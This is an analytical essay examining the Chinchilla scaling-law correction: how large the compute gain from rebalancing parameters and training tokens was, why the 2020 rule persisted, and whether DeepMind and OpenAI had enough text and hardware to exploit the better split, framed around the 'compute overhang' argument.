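Rounding causes almost 90% of the printed formula's poor fit to the data, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' likelihood scores. But early stopping contributes more to the inflated gains because it distorts the slopes, and an error in a slope grows as the formula is extrapolated from the small models in the data to a model the size of Gopher.

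MT-NLG wasted a much larger share of its compute than PaLM did, because it was trained on only half a token per parameter. PaLM was slightly bigger but was trained on almost three times as much text.

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 2.0-fold gain equals about six months of growth, and the 3.9-fold gain from the printed constants equals almost a year.

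### How firm the factor of two is

The corrected constants are also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 1,293 for the 2,085 in the text penalty. The standard error of the unavoidable loss is 0.03, slightly more than Chinchilla's entire lead over Gopher, but it does not directly affect the estimate of that lead because the unavoidable loss is the same for both models and cancels out in the subtraction. Videau and colleagues warn that the unavoidable loss is especially hard to pin down because the other constants can shift to make up for a wrong value, so very different sets of constants fit the data almost equally well. The predictions from these sets can still differ for much larger models.

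The five runs that Epoch AI left out are another reason for caution. They had the fewest tokens per parameter of all, fewer than 0.4, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues do not know why. If severe undertraining really is that harmful, the formula is too kind to models like MT-NLG and perhaps to Gopher, which had 1.1 tokens per parameter, and the true gains are larger. (They also fitted the formula with these five runs included, but the constants they list for that fit contradict each other. The two exponents imply that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.57, while the same table has 0.51.)

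Measurements of the finished models, which don't depend on the formula, show a larger improvement than it predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the perplexity of Gopher and Chinchilla on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Gopher scored 7.75 and Chinchilla 7.16. Because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, these scores correspond to a difference in loss of 0.079, three times what the corrected formula predicts. On the Pile, the smallest improvement on any part was nearly 3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

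These measurements are consistent with a gain above two but don't establish one. The unavoidable loss varies by type of text, so the gap on Wikipedia articles may differ from the gap on the training mixture. Chinchilla's better optimizer, and any test passages that leaked into its training text, would also widen the measured gap for reasons unrelated to rebalancing.

The best estimate for Gopher is therefore a gain of about twofold, though a threefold or fourfold gain is possible. Either supports the premise that the same compute could have trained a stronger model. Whether that model would be "clearly" stronger is partly a matter of taste, but DeepMind would have needed at least twice Gopher's compute to get the same improvement another way.

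### A Gopher of any size

In July 2022, the forum writer nostalgebraist made the stronger claim, in *chinchilla's wild implications*, that Chinchilla beats any model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, however large. If this is true, the developers of 2020 to 2022 would never have reached Chinchilla's level by adding parameters alone.

In the printed formula, the size penalty shrinks to zero as N grows without limit, so an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.690 + 0.251 = 1.941. That is 0.0045 higher than Chinchilla's loss of 1.937.

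That margin is much smaller than the rounding error. With the unrounded 2022 constants, the infinite model has a loss of 1.914 and Chinchilla 1.921, so the claim already fails, although a model would need about 120 trillion parameters to draw level. With the corrected constants it fails by more. The infinite model reaches 1.949 and Chinchilla 1.974, which leaves room for a size penalty of 0.0246:

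N = (482.01/0.0246)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 2.2 trillion parameters.

A model of that size would match Chinchilla if trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times Gopher's compute. Besiroglu and colleagues mention that nostalgebraist's post and some of Epoch AI's own work relied on the faulty fit.

The corrected formula removes the support for the claim but doesn't disprove it. A model with 2.2 trillion parameters and 300 billion tokens would have 0.14 tokens per parameter, far fewer than Gopher, and the formula may well overestimate how well such models perform. The five discarded runs and Videau and colleagues' finding that extra parameters help less when text is scarce both suggest this. Developers who kept to 300 billion tokens would still have needed at least several times more compute to match Chinchilla, which was trained on more text with about the compute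 they already had.

### Why some estimates are higher

Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from rebalancing at 3.7 for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. That budget is about a fortieth of Gopher's, and the 3.7 is based on a different comparison from the 3.9 for Gopher, so the similarity of the two figures is a coincidence.

They assumed that developers had followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues exactly, rather than starting from models that anyone had trained. At this budget, that advice means training a model with 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. They calculated this model's loss from the constants printed in 2022. With the corrected constants and the same assumption, the gain falls from 3.7 to about 2.4.

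The gain in their formula rises with compute, because the 2020 advice puts a larger share of compute into parameters as budgets grow. The gain is close to 1 at the small scales where Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments, and 13 at Gopher's compute. The figure of 13 is for a hypothetical model that follows the 2020 advice, with about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher on far more text than that, so it had much less to gain from rebalancing.

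In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) similarly compared the two scaling rules and found gains ranging from a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM. They argue that the 2020 rule describes actual practice fairly well, because they consider the ratios used for GPT-3 (about 1.7 tokens per parameter) and PaLM (1.44) close to what it implies. Under Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule, developers would use much less text. With GPT-3's compute, they would train a model of roughly 510 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or 0.2 tokens per parameter. A good part of the disagreement over the size of the gain therefore comes from different interpretations of the 2020 rule.

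Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, looked at 45 language models published between January 2018 and August 2022. On the fitted trend, model size tripled each year and the number of tokens grew 2.3-fold, so parameters grew as compute to the power 0.57 and tokens as compute to the power 0.43. These exponents are about midway between the 2020 advice (0.73 and 0.27) and the fitted formula of 2022 (0.46 and 0.54), so gains calculated by assuming that everyone followed the 2020 advice are probably too high. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which recipe many developers used, and they do not present their figure as causal evidence.

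Their work is more useful for comparing rebalancing with other advances. In experiments on small models, they removed modern components from a transformer one at a time and found that most contributed a gain of less than a factor of two. By that standard, even the lower estimates make rebalancing a substantial improvement. Switching to transformers from the LSTM, an older type of network, gave a much larger gain, which they extrapolate to be 352-fold at 2023 compute levels.

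Nardo also estimated that Google had spent about $12 million on training PaLM and wasted $9 million of it. The estimate compares PaLM with a model of 45 billion parameters trained on 1.75 trillion tokens, which would reach the same loss under the printed formula with a quarter of the compute.

Nardo assumed that PaLM had trained on 585 billion tokens, when the true number was 780 billion. Putting this right makes surprisingly little difference, as the wasted share only falls from 75% to 72%. The choice of constants matters much more. With the corrected ones, the cheapest model that matches PaLM needs 1.46 × 10²⁴ FLOP against PaLM's 2.53 × 10²⁴, so the waste was about 42%. On a bill of $12 million that is $5 million. (The bill is itself a rough figure, since the cost estimate that Nardo cites runs from $9 million to $23 million.)

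### Small differences in loss and large differences in scores

Chinchilla's loss is only 0.026, or 1.3%, lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on the MMLU exam questions. Part of the explanation is that most of the loss is unavoidable, 1.817 of Gopher's 2.000 by the corrected formula. Chinchilla's lead is 14% of the remaining 0.182.

Such a reduction would otherwise take much more compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) compares how fast the avoidable loss falls as compute, C, grows and developers allocate it optimally. The loss falls as C to the power −0.155 with the original 2022 fit and −0.178 with Epoch AI's. Even on the faster estimate, doubling the compute removes only 12% of the avoidable loss, or about 0.02 for a model like Gopher, so a difference in loss that looks negligible can represent a doubling of training compute.

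Small differences per token also add up over a passage. With an average lead of 0.026 nats per token, Chinchilla gives the actual text of a 100-token passage a probability about 13 times higher than Gopher does.

Test scores can make a small improvement look even larger. A model gets full marks or nothing on a multiple-choice question, so a slight shift in probability can change the result if the right answer was just behind a wrong one. Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. If a problem takes ten steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 35% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 92% of the time solves 43%.

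This does not make it possible to calculate a compute-equivalent gain from a test score. The corrected formula's predicted losses for GPT-3 and Gopher differ by only 0.009, about a third of the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Yet Gopher beat GPT-3 on MMLU by 16 points, twice Chinchilla's margin over Gopher. OpenAI and DeepMind had trained on different text, and the formula cannot account for that because it counts tokens regardless of their content.

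## Why the better split went unnoticed until 2022

The third premise of the overhang argument is that developers lacked only knowledge of the right split between parameters and tokens. This is true only if the 2020 advice was a mistake that people could have corrected at the time, and if that advice was the reason developers built such large models. If they built them because text was hard to get, knowing the right split would not have been enough.

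### The learning-rate explanation

Kaplan and colleagues trained almost every model on the same schedule of 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens per step, or 131 billion tokens in all. The learning rate rose during the first 3,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve to zero at the end of the run. They used a model's loss partway through the run to estimate how it would do with less text.

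Hoffmann and colleagues objected that judging short runs by the loss partway through longer ones makes short runs look worse than they are, since a run stopped early does worse than one planned for that length.

An invented example shows how this could distort the result. Suppose the best training length is 2 billion tokens at some budget and 20 billion at a hundred times that budget. Tokens and parameters then both grow tenfold, and both exponents are 0.5. Now suppose the schedule mainly worsens the results of the shortest runs. At the small budget, the 2-billion-token run does so poorly that a model half the size, trained on 4 billion tokens, seems best. At the large budget, 20 billion tokens is still best. Tokens now seem to grow only fivefold and parameters twentyfold, which gives an exponent of 0.65 for parameters. Extrapolating from that exponent to even larger budgets would lead to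 models that are too large.

The example only works if the penalty differs between runs. If every run looks worse by about the same amount, the same model is still the best at each budget. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that at budgets like those of the 2020 study, the best run never uses more than 10 billion tokens. At that point a 131-billion-token cosine schedule has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%, so the runs that determine the best split have all had almost no decay. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split.

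The Chinchilla paper also pointed out that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of its own had more than 500 million. This second point has held up better, because the faults later researchers found all affected small models most.

### Parameters left out of the count

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of their parameter counts because, with embeddings included, performance seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size. Without embeddings, models of different depths fell on a single curve. Kaplan and colleagues also left out the compute used by the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Both omissions are trivial in a large model, but the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained has 5.2 million parameters with the final layer included and only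 0.33 million by Kaplan's method.

Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out what this does to the exponent. If models keep the same proportions as they grow, the embeddings grow in line with the model's width and the other parameters with the cube of the width. Writing N for the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues counted, the total is therefore roughly

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

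where the constant comes from the dimensions of the DeepMind team's models. The two parts are equal at about 10 million counted parameters. Well below that, the embeddings dominate, and total size grows only as the cube root of the counted size.

This changes the best split as measured. In the 2022 loss formula, the best N grows as compute to the power β/(α + β). For very small models, the penalty for limited size now shrinks as N to the power α/3 instead of α, so the exponent becomes

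β/(α/3 + β) = 0.3658/(0.1159 + 0.3658) ≈ 0.76

with Epoch AI's corrected constants. For large models, the same constants give 0.51.

The 2020 study covered models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models across that range and fitted them using the 2020 study's method of counting parameters. The exponent was 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones, close to the published 0.73. Researchers who counted this way could therefore have found something like the 2020 rule even if parameters and tokens should grow equally.

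They also trained five tiny models, from 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings, from the same training runs. They then tested the learning-rate explanation. With a single cosine schedule per model, as in the 2020 study, the exponent was 0.46, and with a separate schedule for each training length it was 0.49. Hoffmann and colleagues' diagnosis implies that this change should lower the exponent, but it rose slightly. (These models read only 16 tokens of context at a time, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger ones.)

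### Correcting the 2020 method one step at a time

Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 method and then corrected it in stages. They analyzed more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The runs used OpenWebText2, which resembles the text in the 2020 study, and RefinedWeb, a larger collection of web pages. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each stage, and the range of the best tokens-per-parameter ratio across the budgets they tested.

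| Stage | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 method | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to run length | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

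The warmup is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises. In the 2020 study it always lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient to finish it. At 20 tokens per parameter, for example, a model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million tokens. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

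A warmup that is too long makes short runs look worse than they are and does the most harm at small budgets, which is the mechanism in the invented example. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind therefore seem to have been right about the kind of error but wrong about which part of the schedule caused it. Porian and colleagues accept that "learning rate schedule" could be read to include the warmup. But the experiment that Hoffmann and colleagues cited varied only the decay, and later papers took decay to be the cause.

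Matching the learning-rate decay to the run length lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The last stage reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate, so decay isn't needed to get the 2022 result. Decay lowers the loss, and by more as compute grows, but it has little effect on which model size is best.

The last stage deals mainly with batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. With the fixed batch of half a million tokens, the best run for a small model lasted only a few hundred steps, probably too few. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this problem and used a theory of batch size to correct their measured exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but restored the other two faults, they got 0.717. The remaining error in the published figure therefore comes mostly from the uncounted final layer and the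 long warmup.

The two 2024 papers agree that the 2022 exponent is about right, but disagree on how much each fault in the 2020 study contributed to the discrepancy. Pearce and Song attribute most of it to how parameters were counted, but in Porian and colleagues' staged experiments, counting the final layer closes only between two fifths and half of the gap. Porian and colleagues also object that Pearce and Song's analysis reproduces the corrected 0.73, not the raw 0.88, because it doesn't account for the warmup. The staged experiments are better evidence because they used about a thousand times more compute than Pearce and Song's and roughly matched the scale of the 2020 study.

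The size of each step in the table may depend on the order in which the team applied the corrections. The team also tuned the optimizer only on models of up to 108 million parameters, each trained at 20 tokens per parameter. This could favour that ratio, although they estimate that the effect is small.

Another possible cause is the training text. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, measured an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and suggested that cleaner text favours larger models. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of it. Differences in text probably explain little of the gap between 0.50 and 0.73.

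### Whether developers followed the rule

The mistaken rule explains the undertrained models only if developers acted on it, and OpenAI did not apply it literally to GPT-3. For GPT-3's training compute, the formula gives more than 500 billion parameters. That figure assumes very small batches. Training at the batch size that Kaplan and colleagues recommend takes twice the compute, which lowers the figure to about 310 billion. OpenAI built a model with 175 billion parameters and trained it on more text than it would have under the formula.

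Kaplan and colleagues had noted that hardware constraints usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than is efficient. Their advice encouraged developers to build larger models, but practical limits restricted how large those models could be.

Nardo's study of 45 language models found a trend that fell between the two rules, which is consistent with this explanation. Nardo calculated how parameters and tokens would have grown if developers had followed each rule exactly and total compute had grown at its actual rate, a factor of 6.8 a year.

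| | Growth in parameters per year | Growth in tokens per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule | 4.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Actual trend | 3.0-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 2022 fitted formula | 2.4-fold | 2.8-fold |

The trend cannot show how much influence the 2020 paper had, because it includes two years before the paper's advice existed and mixes the largest models with much smaller ones.

Developers of the largest models may have copied one another more than they followed any formula. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the habit of using about 300 billion tokens to both the 2020 paper and GPT-3's training set-up, and these two influences are hard to separate. Gopher used 1.6 times GPT-3's compute, and the 2020 rule calls for only 14% more tokens for that increase. A developer who believed the rule therefore had little reason not to copy GPT-3's token count.

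### Whether the gain was free

Forum readers of the 2022 paper disagreed about what it implied for the pace of AI progress. One commenter pointed out that the answer depends on why developers had used so little text. If they had trusted a mistaken rule, they could now train better models with the same compute, and progress should speed up. But they may have used more parameters because text is harder to scale up. In that case, the better split would be harder to adopt, and the finding might even be a reason to expect slower progress.

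Another commenter replied that the mistaken rule was to blame. The developers had trained for less than one epoch, so they had not used all the text they already had. The commenter also argued that extra money would still have helped more if spent on collecting text than on compute.

The observation about unused text is strong, because a developer short of text would be expected to use all of it, perhaps several times, before paying for a larger model. OpenAI did not train on more than half of its filtered web pages. The claim about money is weaker, because the commenter gave no figures for what more text would have cost. Leftover text also shows only that developers could have trained for longer, not that they had enough text for the best split.

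In a comment under the 2022 analysis, Nardo blamed DeepMind for the compute wasted on PaLM, saying it had not shared its results with Google Brain, the Google laboratory that trained the model. Both laboratories belonged to Alphabet. If Nardo is right, the problem lasted longer because Google Brain did not know what DeepMind had already found, but Nardo gave no evidence of what DeepMind had shared.

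### How the rule discouraged its own test

Nardo observed that a mistaken scaling law can persist because it discourages the training runs that would refute it. To test the 2020 rule, a developer had to use a given amount of compute to train a much smaller model on much more text, which was wasteful according to the rule. Developers usually train a model of the largest size only once, so they had no second run in which to try a smaller model with more text.

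Following the rule also appeared to work. Each new model used more compute than the last, and Gopher did beat GPT-3. DeepMind could not tell from that result that a smaller model could have done better. Small departures from the rule would not have revealed much either, because by Kaplan and colleagues' own formula, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

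A follow-up study in 2020 by Kaplan and other researchers seemed to confirm the earlier result, finding an exponent of about 0.73 for kinds of data other than language. Porian and colleagues point out that this study had the same uncounted final layer and long warmup, so it could not expose either fault.

In the original paper, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their trends contradicted each other at large scale. Their rule increased the amount of text so slowly that the loss they predicted for efficient training would eventually fall below the lowest loss that much text could support. They concluded that their scaling laws must break down by that point, at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance there. In hindsight, a simpler explanation is that they had underestimated how fast the text should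 grow.

In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), Kaplan and his colleagues listed other doubts, including that they might have failed to tune an important setting and that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs. They judged the choice of learning rate schedule "mostly irrelevant" after testing several on a model with 3 million parameters. But the test compared the results of finished runs, and estimating the best split depends on runs that stop early.

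None of this took much compute to check. DeepMind trained two models at 10²¹ FLOP each, one near the optimal size under each rule, using less than 1% of GPT-3's compute in total. All the experiments by Porian and colleagues together took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, again roughly 1%. Porian and colleagues already knew which answer to look for, and the DeepMind team needed many more runs to find it. Even so, the third premise largely holds for the split itself, because any laboratory that could train a model like GPT-3 had enough compute to find the error, though laboratories following the rule had little reason to look for one.

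## Whether the chips and the text were on hand

A developer who knew the right split between model size and training text in 2020 would still have needed enough text for a smaller model, and chips that could process it in a reasonable time. The fourth premise of the overhang argument is that developers had both. DeepMind clearly had the text, since it went on to train Chinchilla, but OpenAI's position takes more arithmetic to establish.

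### DeepMind's text

DeepMind trained Chinchilla on MassiveText, the collection it had built for Gopher. Its paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), reports that the collection has 2.35 billion documents and that 99% of the text is in English. The collection's six parts total 2.35 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as many as Gopher processed in training. DeepMind gathered the text in 2020, finishing with the web pages and code in November, the month Gopher's training began.

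Hoffmann and colleagues slightly changed the proportions of the training data for Chinchilla, and they report how many passes the model made through each part. The numbers of passes for Gopher are calculated.

| Part of MassiveText | Tokens held | Share of training, Gopher | Share of training, Chinchilla | Passes, Gopher | Passes, Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages) | 506 billion | 48% | 45% | 0.28 | 1.24 |
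| Books | 560 billion | 27% | 30% | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| C4 (web pages) | 182 billion | 10% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| News | 676 billion | 10% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GitHub (code) | 422 billion | 3% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 2% | 1% | 1.5 | 3.40 |

DeepMind could therefore have trained Chinchilla instead of Gopher at the end of 2020 without collecting more text. Roughly 9% of Chinchilla's tokens were repeats, nearly all of them from MassiveWeb, but DeepMind could have avoided these too, since more than 500 billion tokens of news and 360 billion of code went unused. When the team compared seven mixtures for Gopher, the one that did well on all the tests took about half its text from MassiveWeb, so repeating some of those pages probably seemed better than adding more news.

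MassiveText was also ready to use. DeepMind had already filtered out low-quality and repetitive web pages, and had removed near-duplicate documents from everything except Wikipedia and the code. (It admits that a lot of repetition remains within documents, so the amount of distinct text is somewhat lower than the token count.)

DeepMind had ample text, but not an unlimited amount. By the loss formula as fitted in 2022, the best use of Gopher's compute was a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, slightly more than all of MassiveText. With Chinchilla's mixture, that would have meant going through MassiveWeb more than twice. This may be why Hoffmann and colleagues gave the dataset as one reason for choosing 70 billion parameters, the top of their estimated range. Later corrections to the formula suggest that DeepMind lost nothing by choosing the larger size.

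### OpenAI's text

At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute could have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens. Brown and colleagues list five sources of text that total 499 billion tokens. OpenAI would have had to train on all of this text twice or find about as much again.

Two passes is only an average, because OpenAI sampled the data unevenly. The last column below shows the reported passes scaled up to 1 trillion tokens with the same mixture.

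| Source | Tokens held | Passes in 300 billion tokens | Passes in 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered (web pages) | 410 billion | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 billion | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 0.43 | 1.4 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3.4 | 11.3 |

Ten passes through WebText2 is a lot, since Brown and colleagues thought even two or three passes through the small sources meant accepting a little overfitting. A model that overfits learns the particular training text and does worse on new text. OpenAI would probably have shifted the mixture towards Common Crawl. If it had sampled all the text evenly, it would have gone through no source more than about twice.

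OpenAI could also have collected more text. It took 41 monthly batches from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes, so a looser filter would have left much more. Brown and colleagues mention a version of nearly a trillion words, or about 1.4 trillion tokens, but they had found that lightly filtered versions were of lower quality than curated text. MassiveText is better evidence that good text was available. DeepMind assembled it over several months of the same year from raw text that its documentation describes as publicly available, and its books alone contain more tokens than OpenAI's entire collection.

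By the corrected loss formula, about two thirds of the possible improvement was available without repeating text or adding new text. If OpenAI had spent GPT-3's compute on a single pass through its 499 billion tokens, the model would have had 105 billion parameters and a predicted loss of 1.998, compared with 2.009 for GPT-3 and 1.992 for the model with 51 billion parameters. But the formula doesn't account for the mix of sources. A single pass would have raised Common Crawl's share of the training text from 60% to 82%, and OpenAI would have considered that mix lower in quality.

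So DeepMind had all the text it needed, and OpenAI had about half of it, with more within reach.

### Time on the chips

Two training runs that use the same compute can take different amounts of time. Many chips can share the work within a training step by dividing up the batch of tokens, the parameters or both. But the steps must run one after another, because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Training a smaller model on more text takes more steps, with less work to share among the chips in each step.

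DeepMind used smaller batches for Chinchilla than for Gopher and doubled the batch size midway through both runs. The step counts below are based on the assumption that each doubling came after half the run's tokens.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per batch, first half | 3 million | 1.5 million |
| Tokens per batch, second half | 6 million | 3 million |
| Steps | 75,000 | 700,000 |
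| FLOP per step, first half | 5.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3 × 10¹⁷ |

Chinchilla took about nine times as many steps, and each step took an eighth of the computation, since the model was a quarter of the size and the batch half as large. (The two factors do not quite cancel, because Chinchilla used slightly more compute.)

Gopher trained for 920 hours on 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips, or 44 seconds per step. If the same chips had performed Chinchilla's operations at the same rate, each step would have taken 5.5 seconds and the whole run 45 days, compared with Gopher's 38. The extra week would hardly have been an obstacle, but it is less clear whether the chips could have kept up that rate with so much less work in each step.

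*Scaling Language Models* reports that with batches of 6 million tokens, Gopher's chips spent only 59% of their time on the model's main calculations. Another 9% went on pipelining, in which groups of chips handle successive layers and sometimes sit idle waiting for one another, and 3% on combining results and updating the parameters. With batches of 3 million tokens, these last two figures roughly doubled. Chinchilla's batches were smaller still, so it would have lost more time this way on the same set-up.

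On the other hand, a smaller model is easier to fit into memory. Gopher's parameters and optimizer state took up 2.5 tebibytes, while each chip core had 16 gibibytes, so DeepMind had to spread a single copy of the model over at least 160 cores. The chips also spent 17% of their time recalculating intermediate results that they had no room to store. Chinchilla would have needed about a third as much memory for its parameters and optimizer state, even with the higher-precision copy of the parameters that DeepMind added. These savings may have made up for the smaller batches, but the published measurements don't show whether they did.

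### PaLM's developers on small models and large clusters

In 2022, the Google team that built PaLM gave training time as a reason for caution about smaller models. Training a smaller model on fewer chips takes proportionally longer for the same compute, while keeping all the chips makes them hard to use efficiently without a much larger batch. PaLM's batches had already reached 4 million tokens, and the team did not know whether a model would learn as much from each token in even larger batches.

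The warning about using fewer chips is right. DeepMind did not need pipelining for models that fitted on a single pod of 1,024 chips, but training Chinchilla on one pod would have taken about six months at Gopher's speed per chip.

Chinchilla is evidence against the warning about batch size, since DeepMind trained a model a quarter of Gopher's size with smaller batches rather than larger ones. It is not a clean test, though, because Chinchilla may have run on newer chips than Gopher did. Hoffmann and colleagues list the hardware for all their models as TPUv3 and TPUv4. They also made their models slightly shallower than earlier research recommended so that they would train faster on this hardware.

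Larger batches might have worked too. The limit is the critical batch size, beyond which adding more tokens to each batch brings diminishing returns. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that this limit depends mainly on the amount of training text rather than on model size. If that holds for large models, a developer who moves compute from parameters to text can also use larger batches, which answers much of the objection. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their fitted formula as

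critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens.

This comes to 5.7 million tokens for Gopher's training text and 11.7 million for Chinchilla's. At 11.7 million tokens per batch, Chinchilla would have needed only about 120,000 steps.

That is a long way to extrapolate from such small models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that in the open OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size rose quickly early in training and then levelled off. Adding more text may therefore not keep raising it. Still, Hoffmann and colleagues cited earlier research suggesting that batches larger than theirs were possible.

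Training would have been easier for OpenAI, because it could have kept GPT-3's batch size of 3.2 million tokens. The smaller model would then have taken about 320,000 steps instead of GPT-3's 94,000, but each step would have needed less than a third as much computation. Even with batches of 2 million tokens, which OpenAI used for a model with 13 billion parameters, the run would have taken about 510,000 steps, fewer than Chinchilla's.

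Time becomes a bigger problem at larger scales. The 2020 advice had an advantage here, because Kaplan and colleagues expected larger batches to absorb nearly all the extra text, so that the number of steps would grow only as compute to the power 0.03. A hundredfold increase in compute would then need only 15% more steps. When text and parameters grow equally, the same increase in compute calls for ten times the text, and the number of steps more than triples if batches grow according to Zhang and colleagues' formula. Rebalancing therefore lengthens training in a way that a count of operations leaves out, but at the scale of GPT-3 and Gopher, probably by days or weeks.

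### One laboratory's budget and everyone else's hardware

DeepMind could have trained a model like Chinchilla with the budget it spent on Gopher. Other owners of 4,096 similar chips might not have been able to do the same, because they lacked DeepMind's text and experience.

Text was probably the biggest gap. In 2021 an outsider could download C4, which has 182 billion tokens, and the Pile, whose roughly 800 gigabytes come to about 180 billion tokens at MassiveText's average of about 4.5 bytes per token. Together they hold about a quarter of the tokens Chinchilla used, before allowing for overlap. The rest would have had to come from the open web, and raw pages are much less useful for training than cleaned ones. When DeepMind trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on MassiveWeb at successive stages of cleaning, simple quality filters greatly improved the results and removing duplicates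 improved them further. DeepMind published its cleaning rules but not the software, so an outsider would have had to rebuild the whole process.

An outsider would also have needed engineers who knew how to keep a large run going. DeepMind's engineers had learned some of this by training Gopher, a larger model, before Chinchilla. To keep Gopher's training stable, they had to limit the size of its parameter adjustments more strictly than for most of their smaller models. They later found that storing the parameters at low precision had made Gopher perform somewhat worse. For Chinchilla, they fixed this by also keeping a higher-precision copy of the parameters.

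Moving compute from parameters to tokens makes the engineering easier, but it shifts some of the work from splitting models across chips to collecting and cleaning text. GPT-3's equivalent with 41 billion parameters would have needed far less splitting. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had trained a model with 20 billion parameters by February 2022, so models of roughly this size were no longer out of reach for people outside the largest companies. But the smaller model would have needed 777 billion tokens, more than OpenAI had collected for GPT-3.

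Finally, outsiders needed the result, which they could read from March 2022. The DeepMind paper did not supply the training text, which had taken months to assemble. A laboratory with the chips could use the finding on its next run if it already had a large collection of cleaned text. Otherwise it faced months of collecting first.

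## Whether a gain from rebalancing counts as an overhang

DeepMind had the text and chips to train a stronger model with Gopher's compute. The last premise of the argument is that this kind of missed gain counts as an overhang. Forecasters use the term for several different situations, and the 2022 result is direct evidence about only one of them.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that existing compute could already train stronger models might be about the models developers had finished training, the amount of compute they had used to train them, or all the chips in the world.

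Trained models often have abilities that nobody has drawn out yet. Hoffmann and colleagues report an example from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Gopher answered 29.5% correctly when it was given only the question, and 43.7% when the prompt also contained ten worked examples. That gain required no further training. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can have a similar effect. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) mentions a 2022 experiment in which fine-tuning on model-written solutions raised a score on school mathematics problems from 74% to 82%.

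Chinchilla is not an example of this, because DeepMind trained it from scratch and left Gopher's parameters unchanged. With no worked examples, Chinchilla scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA, almost the same as Gopher scored with ten. Better prompting therefore helped Gopher about as much as better training did here. The two improvements are separate and can be combined, and Chinchilla reached 66.7% with ten examples.

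The compute used to train Gopher could have trained Chinchilla instead. But DeepMind had already used that compute, so the Chinchilla result could only improve the next training run.

The claim that the world's existing hardware could support a leap is much bigger, and it depends on how many chips exist and how many of them one developer could gather. Rebalancing would have made a budget like Gopher's go about twice as far, but that does not show that a far larger budget was available. *Taboo "compute overhang"* adds that forecasters need to know how much hardware a laboratory uses and could use, and that the global supply is irrelevant.

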